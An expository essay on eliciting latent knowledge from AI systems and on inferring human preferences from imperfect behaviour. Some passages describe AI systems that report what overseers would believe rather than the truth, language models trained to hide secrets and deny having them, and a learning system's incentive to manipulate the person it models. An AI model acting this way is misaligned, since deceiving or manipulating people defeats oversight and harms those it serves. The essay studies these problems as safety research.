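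One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label whether the diamond is still there. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers three of them and exploits one. An observer who happens to check three others finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer answers incorrectly, while the direct translator answers correctly, so the two no longer score the same.

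The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which simulates someone who patiently checks all hundred weaknesses and so also matches the operator's labels. Its only errors are where the predictor missed the tampering, and the direct translator makes those errors too. But if the vault's AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, even the patient person would find nothing, and the simulator would report that the diamond was safe.

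The builder could have AI assistants teach people about transistors first. This fails if training a network to predict well takes much less computing power than training assistants that can explain everything the network has learned. The network would then always have learned things that people had not yet been taught.

A more speculative version searches directly for the change to the human's own Bayesian network that would make her predictions most accurate, and asks her to adopt it. In the worst case, the best network has no variable for "diamond", so she could predict every pixel of the video without being able to say whether the diamond was there. This is the problem of ontology identification again, although the report considers the mismatch unlikely to look like a clean change from atoms to quantum fields. Its greater concern is messy internal computations that people would not recognise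 as concepts.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, some other difference between them might. A designer can choose a penalty $C(r)$ and minimise $L(r) + \lambda C(r)$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Since both reporters have zero loss, this favours the one with the smaller penalty.

Penalising complexity can favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but this method fails as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, which is when the owner most needs it. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary from one set of variables to another. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes 100 units to specify. If the predictor represents the vault as a collection of solid objects, the dictionary might take 5 units, so the penalty selects the translator. The dictionary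 might take 40 units if the predictor represents the vault as molecules, and 300 if it represents it as quantum fields. In the quantum fields case, the penalty selects the simulator, which still takes only about 100 units.

Another penalty increases with each step of the predictor's computation that the reporter depends on. To predict the video, the predictor first computes what the thief does and then what the camera shows. The direct translator needs only the steps up to the diamond leaving the pedestal, whereas the human simulator needs the finished video and so incurs a larger penalty.

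The counterexample is a careful thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may or may not steal it. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that a human will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, the penalty on computation rewards it.

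Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the public for further ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, although most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. Some suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator must give the same answer whenever the videos are identical. A bad reporter can still get that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

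One prize-winning proposal penalises a reporter for sudden changes in its answers. Suppose a thief tries repeatedly to put up his screen, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing about the world changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, yet the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator. But the designer can measure only how much the predictor's internal state changes, which may be a poor guide to how much the world changes. If the predictor describes the vault in something like sentences, inserting "not" barely alters its state but reverses the meaning, so the direct translator also has to change its answer abruptly.

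None of these counterexamples shows that a penalty would fail on a real network. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and his co-authors' views differed.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of what the table shows. They call an agent's answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ honest if the agent's own model, $\mathcal{M}^A$, makes no other answer more probable given what the agent observes, $o$:

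$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the person or program marking it would rate most likely. This generalises the human simulator, where the marker is always a person.

If the marker makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that achieves the best possible score is an evaluation simulator. If the marker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the outcome depends on the training method. A method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion, and the difference appears only when someone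 submits code with a bug too subtle for her to find.

The theorem concerns what may happen, not how often training produces an honest agent. Real training algorithms find some solutions more easily than others, and nobody knows whether they favour honest agents. The proof covers only methods that judge agents by their behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the network. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when their ontologies match.

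### Can a few easy cases settle all the hard ones?

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a reply to ARC's request for feedback, tries to show that no automatic method could safely extend a concept from a limited set of examples. It considers a yes-or-no question and an "easy set" of cases that people can answer perfectly. An automated ontology identifier takes labelled cases from the easy set, together with a predictor, and returns a reporter that is guaranteed never to output "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and to output "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

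These guarantees sound modest, but together they allow the following procedure:

1. Train a reporter on the easy set.
2. Find the new cases in which it says "yes". The safety guarantee makes those answers correct, so add the cases to the easy set.
3. Train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, and repeat.

The procedure can get stuck only if no predictor computes anything useful about the remaining cases, so if a useful predictor always exists, the procedure can stop only when it has answered every case. The post doesn't prove that the procedure would get that far, but treats even the possibility as absurd. As with carbon-14, how to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on what people want it for, and the training data contained only plain factual questions.

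Suppose a robot surgeon can replace a dog's body with its mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its reversed biochemistry could not digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A reporter trained on ordinary dogs and diamonds would have to treat mirroring as important for the dog but trivial for the diamond.

Several readers of the post objected that repetition cannot create information, because anything the easy cases imply about the hard ones is implied from the start. The writers agreed that the procedure shouldn't work, since they had offered it as a reduction to absurdity. They added that nobody knows how much information the easy cases contain, so the rounds might just be computing what the data already implied.

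Another reader attacked the requirement of perfect safety. Imagine a vault with 20 switches, and so about a million settings, half of them safe, and a predictor that makes one mistake in every 1,024 decisions. If each round adds one setting, the chance of labelling all the safe ones without an error is

$$(1 - 2^{-10})^{2^{19}} < 10^{-222}.$$

The writers conceded that they would probably have to weaken the requirement. They suggested combining several reporters that use different sensors, but this helps only if the reporters make different mistakes.

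The guarantee of progress was also too weak. In the post's other example, a reporter decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and the easy set contains only short, simple ones. A reader pointed out that a reporter could improve in every round by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would make progress forever without understanding a difficult essay. The writers accepted that they might need a guarantee about the share of remaining cases that each round solves.

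The most damaging reply is that the argument starts with questions that have a clear answer, but its conclusion relies on cases where the concept itself becomes doubtful, which ARC had deliberately set aside. A reporter could output "ambiguous" when the diamond has turned to dust, and the planner could choose a plan under which the diamond clearly stays whole.

That still requires the reporter to recognise when a case is ambiguous. A reader suggested that it could refuse to judge cases unlike its training data. For example, if every experienced paraglider in the data has a licence and no novice does, the reporter should refuse to judge an experienced paraglider without a licence. The reply was that a diamond in a new position is also unlike the training data, and nobody wants the reporter to refuse then. It has to know which differences matter, and the mirror-image dog example shows that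 this depends on the question.

One reader argued more simply that two possible worlds could agree on every easy case and differ on a hard one, so a reporter with a strict guarantee must never say "yes" to the hard one. The writers thought this would prove too much, because it would also rule out learning to tell cats from dogs. But cat classifiers have no such guarantee. They work because their training makes some ways of extending the data more likely than others, and those usually match what people mean. The same may be true of reporters. The discussion does establish that a guarantee needs an assumption about how concepts extend to new cases, and that the labels cannot supply this assumption.

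### Reading answers from a model's activations

Experiments on language models can at least show whether a model contains information that a direct translator could read. A common tool is a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text), using learned weights.

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2022). They wanted a probe for truth that needed no human labels. They gave a model the same question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and looked for a probe whose two probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, behaved like those of a statement and its negation. The loss for one question is

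$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to one, and the second prevents the probe from outputting one half for everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the work as part of its evidence for a gap between what models represent and what they report.

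The method doesn't separate ARC's two reporters, though. For the thief with the flawless screen, a truthful probe gives $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$, while a probe for what a human would say gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$. Both have zero loss, because any definite opinion is consistent, even a mistaken one. The experiment shows that a probe can decode something correlated with truth on questions whose answers people know.

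Alex Mallen and colleagues came closer with their "quirky" models, first published in 2023. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was Alice. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's next answer would repeat Bob's errors. In the 2024 version, which used twelve sets of questions, the models' answers were worse at separating true statements from false ones when Bob appeared. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of this lost ability, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those in its training.

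This separates what the model represents as true from what a mistaken character would say, so it rules out one simple kind of simulator. But the people who labelled the questions knew all the right answers, so a probe that had learned "what a well-informed labeller would say" would have scored just as well. In the vault, such a probe could report that the diamond is still there because a labeller would believe it, even if the diamond was gone.

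More recent work looks for facts that a model conceals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- **A secret word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word itself appears nowhere in the training data of 300 conversations.
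- **A coded instruction.** The prompt contains an encoded order, such as to reply in three sentences. The model learns from 43,000 examples to obey the order without revealing it.
- **The user's gender.** From 500 questions and answers the model learns to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny knowing.

Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required those secrets. A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and used various tools to try to guess each secret. It got one guess at the word and five at the instruction, and it chose between two options for the gender.

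Some tools read the model's activations. The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer and shows which words the model would produce if it stopped there. In examples the researchers picked for clarity, it turned up words associated with women while the model was refusing to state the user's gender. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can try to interpret them individually. Both tools consistently helped the auditor, but the most effective methods worked only with text. The auditor either started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret apparently had less effect.

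These results show that a model can represent something about its user, act on it and deny it, and that outsiders can recover it. They don't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because no human was under a false impression. The researchers had planted each secret and told the auditor what kind to look for, whereas the vault's owner doesn't know what to look for. The experiments also used models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are much weaker than the best current systems.

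The closest existing equivalent to ARC's reporter may be the activation oracle, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues described in 2025. It is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, which it takes as input. Its training needs questions with known answers, so the theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies to it as long as the training signal depends only on the answers it gives.

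*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to make the labels more informative. It trains a model on a range of evaluation standards, from poor to good, rather than one, and tells the model which standard applies. In use, the model is told to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This training could teach the model that some evaluators miss things that others catch, which ARC's original labels could not. But if the best evaluator in training is a very careful human, the examples would fit both "honest" and merely "even more careful" as meanings of "ideal".

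To tell the two reporters apart, experimenters would need cases where they know the labellers are wrong. They could record a room with two sensors, show the labellers only one, and train the reporter on cases where that one is enough. They could then test it on cases where the visible sensor misleads, using the hidden sensor to check whether the reporter's answers match the truth or the labellers' beliefs. Fabien Roger and colleagues published benchmarks for detecting this kind of tampering in 2023, and Friedl and colleagues ask for more of them, along with models that have hidden knowledge built in. Passing such a test would still not show that the reporter tells the truth when no sensor can expose a false answer, which is when the vault's owner needs it.

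## Inferring what a person wants when the person makes mistakes

No instrument shows when someone has acted against her own wishes, whereas a hidden sensor in the vault could show when a labeller was wrong about the diamond. Suppose a woman sets out to eat at a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and buys a doughnut. A system watching her can observe the walk and the purchase but not her intention. She may like doughnuts better, or she may have given in to temptation and wish something had kept her away from the shop.

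Researchers describe such behaviour with a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into actions. The noisily rational model is one possible planner. Quite different pairs of planner and reward predict that she buys the doughnut:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | Doughnut 1, café 0 | Bring her doughnuts |
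| Impulsive: overvalues whatever is close | Doughnut 4, café 10 | Suggest a route that avoids the shop |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | Doughnut −1, café 0 | Keep doughnuts away from her |
| Indifferent: buys a doughnut whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

Most people would consider only the first two rows. The difficulty is to say what entitles a learning system to ignore the others.

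### Every reward fits every behaviour

Observation alone does not entitle it to ignore anything, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. Let $R$ be a reward function and $\pi$ the person's policy, meaning what she does in every possible situation. A planner $p$ is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair $(p, R)$ fits her if

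$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. With that planner, the woman's behaviour is consistent with loving doughnuts, hating them, or caring only about the price of copper.

The theorem already assumes that the system knows exactly what the woman would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. The consultant's train tickets were an easier case because the assistant assumed that hurried and thrifty customers both choose fairly sensibly. Without a similar assumption about the woman's planner, whatever she buys next will also fit every reward.

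The system might hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every reward. Here it runs into a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible one. Write $V^\pi_R$ for the total reward that the system's policy $\pi$ can expect under $R$, and $V^{\max}_R$ and $V^{\min}_R$ for the best and worst totals that any policy could get. Minimising $R$ is the same as maximising $-R$, so the regrets of one policy under $R$ and under $-R$ add up to

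$$(V^{\max}_R - V^\pi_R) + (V^\pi_R - V^{\min}_R) = V^{\max}_R - V^{\min}_R.$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy can have under $R$, so at least one of the two regrets on the left must be half that or more. A robot that fetches the woman a doughnut on alternate days is wrong half the time whether she loves doughnuts or hates them, and no other schedule has a better worst case.

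### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. One might expect the same habit to eliminate the anti-rational doughnut hater. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the description length in bits that Kosoy's score also uses. They then looked at three degenerate pairs that fit any policy $\pi$:

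- The indifferent planner, which always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for all others.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for all others.

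None of these tells a helper anything useful, yet all of them are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Take any pair that fits, including the one a wise friend of the woman would give. Running its planner on its reward produces $\pi$, so a description of the pair is also, with a few extra bits, a description of $\pi$. And a short program can build each degenerate pair out of $\pi$. For the indifferent planner, this gives

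$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every fitting pair $(p, R)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the two short conversion programs.

Suppose her policy takes a million bits to describe, and the conversions take 50 bits altogether. Suppose the friend's account takes 1,000 bits more than the policy, because it also records which of her actions were mistakes. A learner that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit will initially assign the indifferent pair at least $2^{950}$ times the probability of the friend's account. Both fit all the data perfectly, so this ratio never changes.

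A separate result is that if $(p, R)$ fits the person's behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two minus signs cancel, and they add very little to the length of the description. The friend's account of the woman therefore has an alternative of nearly the same length, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always fails to get it.

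### What the theorems leave open

The argument depends on the 1,000 bits in that example, which are only assumed. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. They only conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and that would nearly solve the problem. Their evidence is that judgements of rationality contain a lot of arbitrary-looking detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's biases has to include the sizes of effects like these. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and the order of survey questions can change how someone describes their own values.

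The result also depends on the programming language, as Kosoy's score does. In a language contrived so that the friend's account is a single symbol, that account is the simplest. Even in an ordinary language, accounts of "nearly the same length" may differ by enough bits to matter. If the minus signs added 20 bits, the learner would give the woman's twin about a millionth of the probability of the original, which might be good enough. But nobody has a principled way to pick the language, and in most languages a minus sign adds few bits.

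Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Counting running time does not disfavor the indifferent planner, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a learner could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

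The theorems cover only behaviour, and a person's thoughts may contain more information about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a full house and can lose only if her opponent holds four tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. She calls in either case, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. An observer who could read her reasoning would see whether she was relying on the cards or on his manner. But the observer would need to know which parts of her brain represent cards, which is the vault problem with a human in place of the predictor.

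The same formalism can give a system an incentive to manipulate the person it studies. Her policy includes what she does after seeing a manipulative advertisement. One pair that fits her policy describes her as rational throughout, with a real desire for the advertised product, while another describes her as rational until she saw the advertisement. A system that gives the first account even a small probability may gain by manipulating her into wanting something easy to supply. Soares worried about this incentive in his operator model. The problem gets worse if the operator is irrational, because the system can then also gain by taking decisions away from her.

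People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible. These assumptions cannot be inferred from behaviour. Kosoy's score for serving a goal includes one, because it favours goals that the behaviour achieves unusually well. The woman's anti-rational twin therefore scores badly. The practical questions are which assumptions to build in and how much harm a wrong one does.

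### Predicting people perfectly is not enough

Christiano had described the same difficulty in 2015, without the theorems. In his "easy goal inference problem", a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought the general problem was wide open, even for a simple toy universe.

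He argues that an accurate model of an expert is enough if a system only has to match the expert. To do better than people, the system also needs a model of their mistakes, so that it can separate the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to leave out. The error model is therefore "the main affair" rather than a correction to add at the end. Normal machine learning doesn't help choose an error model, because it scores models by how well they predict, and a perfect prediction of the woman's walk includes the doughnut without marking it as a mistake.

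Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that this holds for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science may never provide the missing answer. The best-supported account of what the human brain is optimising is probably something like reproductive success, which is not the goal people want help with.

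### Writing human errors into the model

One response is to list the mistakes people are known to make and build them into the planner. The example of the café and the doughnut shop comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), where the shop has two branches and the woman enters the one farther from where she started. A rational doughnut lover would have gone to the nearer branch, and a rational café lover would have walked on to the café, so her route looks like a mistake whichever she prefers.

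Hyperbolic discounting explains it. On this model, an outcome worth $U$ that lies $d$ steps in the future counts now as

$$\frac{U}{1 + kd},$$

where $k$ measures impatience. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, so people may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. To apply this to the walk, let $k = 1$, let a doughnut be worth 4 and the café 10, and measure distance in minutes:

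| Option | Value at the start | Value at the shop door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut from the nearer branch, 2 minutes away | 4/3 = 1.33 | Out of the way |
| Doughnut from the branch on the route, 3 minutes away | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/1 = 4.00 |
| Café, 5 minutes away | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

She sets off for the café because it has the highest value at the start, but when she reaches the shop door the doughnut has the highest value, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she plans as though she will value the options at the door the same way she does at the start. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes foresees the temptation. If a six-minute route avoids the shop, she takes it, because the café is still worth 10/7 = 1.43 to her at the start, more than a doughnut from the nearer branch.

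The route now implies that the naive walker values the café between two and three times as much as the doughnut. If she valued it less, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she valued it more, she would have resisted the doughnut. Evans and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning using Bayes' rule, considering a range of possible people who differed in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, planning style and randomness.

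They then compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker had gone to the café twice before, and rated explanations for her latest trip. They rated yielding to temptation highest when she took the direct route, and avoiding temptation highest when she took the detour. In a second experiment, 31 people explained the direct route and 40 the detour in their own words, without being told about the earlier trips. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the program and the people, although temptation now ranked below plain preference and mistaken beliefs.

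In the third experiment, the most relevant to value learning, fifty people saw two trips that ended at the doughnut shop and one that took the detour to the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as a random error. The program that includes temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people agreed. With a margin of error of 7 points, their answers are indistinguishable from an even split, but they still differ from the preference for doughnuts that counting her purchases would suggest.

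Agreement with these judges can confirm that a program reasons about temptation as people do, but not that the program or the people are right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among the priorities for later work. Given the theorems, we would expect this agreement when programmers and judges share the same normative assumptions. The method can also identify only the errors on its list. If a woman bought the doughnut because she can't say no to the shopkeeper, who is her cousin, the method would attribute her purchase to impatience.

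Mistakes can even help an AI infer what a person wants, if it has the right model of her errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to walk near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path doesn't show her preference. An optimist ignores the danger and heads straight for the reward she prefers.

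*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a positive result for a narrow class of problems, namely yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness exceeds 20 per cent. At that threshold, the expected harm of treating a healthy patient equals that of missing a sick one, so $0.8 \times \text{harm of needless treatment} = 0.2 \times \text{harm of a missed case}$. She must therefore regard a missed case as four times as bad as needless treatment, which her decisions in clear-cut cases would not reveal. The paper gives conditions under which an observer can identify this trade-off exactly, even if the decision-maker is not optimal. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the setting assumes that both errors are bad and leaves only their relative weight to learn.

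### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so a system might learn how a person plans as well as her reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether this works in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Learning both is impossible without assumptions, so they tried to add as few as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows her reward in some of those tasks or that she is close to rational.

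Simulated people walked through mazes on a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One was unbiased, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, and two over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would succeed. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. The system had 8,000 demonstrations from each. A neural network that can imitate many planning methods served as the planner.

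Shah and colleagues scored each method by inferring a reward, planning optimally for it, and measuring how much of the person's true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their published figures over the six noiseless and the six noisy people gives:

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
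| Network, assumes a noisily rational person | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learns both from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning calculation, assumes a near-optimal person | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

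Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless considered the gain small compared with the loss from using a network, since an exact calculation obtained 98.1 per cent of the reward for the unbiased person and the learned planners only about 87. The bottom row suggests a more favourable reading of their results. The exact calculation does better when people make no random errors, even if they have systematic biases. But when people make random errors, as real people do, its performance collapses, while the learned planners lose little or nothing.

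Learning from scratch produced almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted the unbiased person's actions in new mazes better than any other method, getting 72.4 per cent right. The exact calculation recovered her reward best but predicted only 25.7 per cent of her actions. (None of the scores is high because several moves are often equally good.) These results support Christiano's point that accuracy is the wrong guide, since a designer who chose the method with the best predictions would have chosen the one that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

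All the people in this experiment were simulated, most of them were close to rational, and the researchers knew their true rewards. The last condition is the hardest to arrange outside a simulation. A system would need some tasks where everybody agrees on what the woman wants, such as getting home, and it would have to assume that she makes the same kind of mistake when choosing lunch.

### Borrowing a planner from cognitive science

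Psychologists' models of where errors come from may constrain the planner better than a list or a network. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) uses one such model to explain context effects. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a cheap hotel and a better-rated one. Adding a third hotel, slightly more expensive and slightly worse than the better-rated one, makes people more likely to choose the better-rated one, even though nobody wants the third. The noisily rational model cannot reproduce this, because in that model the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the values of those two options.

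In the cognitive model, people choose as well as they can from imprecise judgments. They roughly estimate each hotel's overall value and roughly judge which hotel is better on each feature, then pick the one with the highest expected value given both. The decoy is informative because the better-rated hotel clearly beats it on price and rating, which gives people who are unsure of their estimates a reason to think well of that hotel. De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the model because exact inference takes too long.

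They fitted it to four sets of real choices, about hotels, cars, rented properties, and the shapes of voting districts. When extended so that the weight of each feature can depend on the other options, it predicted choices significantly better than the best rival in every set except cars. That may be because there were too few examples of the car options to train on.

The voting district data can also be used to test the inferred values. People said which of two districts looked more compact, and separate small groups ranked larger sets. If a model has recovered what people mean by compact, the values it infers from the pairs should agree with the rankings. In the table, lower prediction error is better. An agreement of 1 means the inferred values and the rankings put the districts in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

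| Model | Error in predicting choices | Agreement with separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| Statistical model in which feature weights depend on context | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| Cognitive model | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| Cognitive model with context-dependent weights | 3,276 | 0.525 |

The purely statistical model predicted choices better than the plain cognitive model, yet it agreed with the rankings less than half as well. This matches the pattern from the mazes, this time with real people. The evidence is limited to six sets of rankings of a geometric judgement, which is quite different from what a person wants out of life. The cognitive model also needed prior assumptions about its settings to infer sensible values. Still, the result supports the view that a theory of why people err can be more useful than extra flexibility.

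A broader version of that view is resource rationality, the idea that biases come from making good use of limited time and memory. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who search only a little way ahead, act, and then plan again, so an observer can infer a person's goal even from a failed plan. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that assuming resource rationality may avoid the identifiability problem, which a preference for simpler explanations could not do.

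The theory that people use their limited resources to pursue their goals rules out the anti-rational twin, in which a person pursues the opposite of her goals. The greedy pair is harder to exclude. A person who wants only to do exactly what she does needs hardly any planning, so she counts as very efficient under the theory. The theory therefore also has to penalize complicated rewards, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose. Armstrong and Mindermann had also considered the approach, but objected that it seems extremely difficult in practice and treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

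### How far a wrong model distorts the answer

All these planners will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the planner causes a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat this as a mathematical question. A person with true reward $R^*$ behaves according to some model $g$, but the learning algorithm assumes a different model $f$. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward $R_h$ for which

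$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

They call $f$ robust to $g$, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if every reward the algorithm could settle on lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one. (They add conditions to exclude odd cases, such as behaviour that $f$ declares impossible.)

The definition needs a distance between rewards that reflects how differently they rank policies. Skalse and Abate use one that first removes all differences that never affect the ranking, then rescales. It is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically, and it is never more than 1. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's wouldn't work, because doubling every reward changes the values a lot without changing the ranking, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's first paper on the subject, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*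 (2022), only classified rewards as equivalent or not equivalent, so it couldn't distinguish a slight error from a severe one.

They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. In the doughnut shop example, suppose an algorithm assumes noisy rationality and has data showing that the woman chooses doughnuts 50.1 per cent of the time. It infers that she slightly prefers them. If a bias that the model omits had lowered that figure by 0.2 points, to 49.9, the algorithm would have inferred that she slightly prefers the café. After rescaling, the two inferred rewards are exact opposites, at the maximum distance of 1.

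If someone's choices are fairly reliable and she still chooses almost evenly, she hardly cares which option she gets, and the distance exaggerates the harm. But someone whose choices are very unreliable may choose almost evenly despite a strong preference, and we can't tell from behaviour alone how reliable a person's choices are.

In their November 2024 article, Skalse and Abate bring these results together and extend them to rewards that a system learns in one environment and uses in another. They do not expect anyone to build a fully accurate model of human choice, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so for them the practical question is how much inaccuracy is tolerable. They cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues which found that being wrong about the options a person had can be catastrophic. They also cite a more encouraging finding from *Human irrationality*, where wrong models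 also caused large errors in experiments, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The theoretical and experimental results are compatible because the theory covers what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible reward, while the experiments tested only some rewards.

### Whether there is a preference to find

Everything so far assumes that the woman has a reward function, however badly she pursues it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt this. To them, a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons for the order. They argue that people construct preferences as needed from values such as health, beauty or honesty. Sometimes people fail to construct one. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. No reward function can represent that, because it gives each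 option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can in that context, and then acts. On this account, the woman at the shop door may have weighed pleasure against health one way at home and another way when she smelled the doughnuts. Asking which weighing was the mistake assumes that she has a settled way of trading one off against the other.

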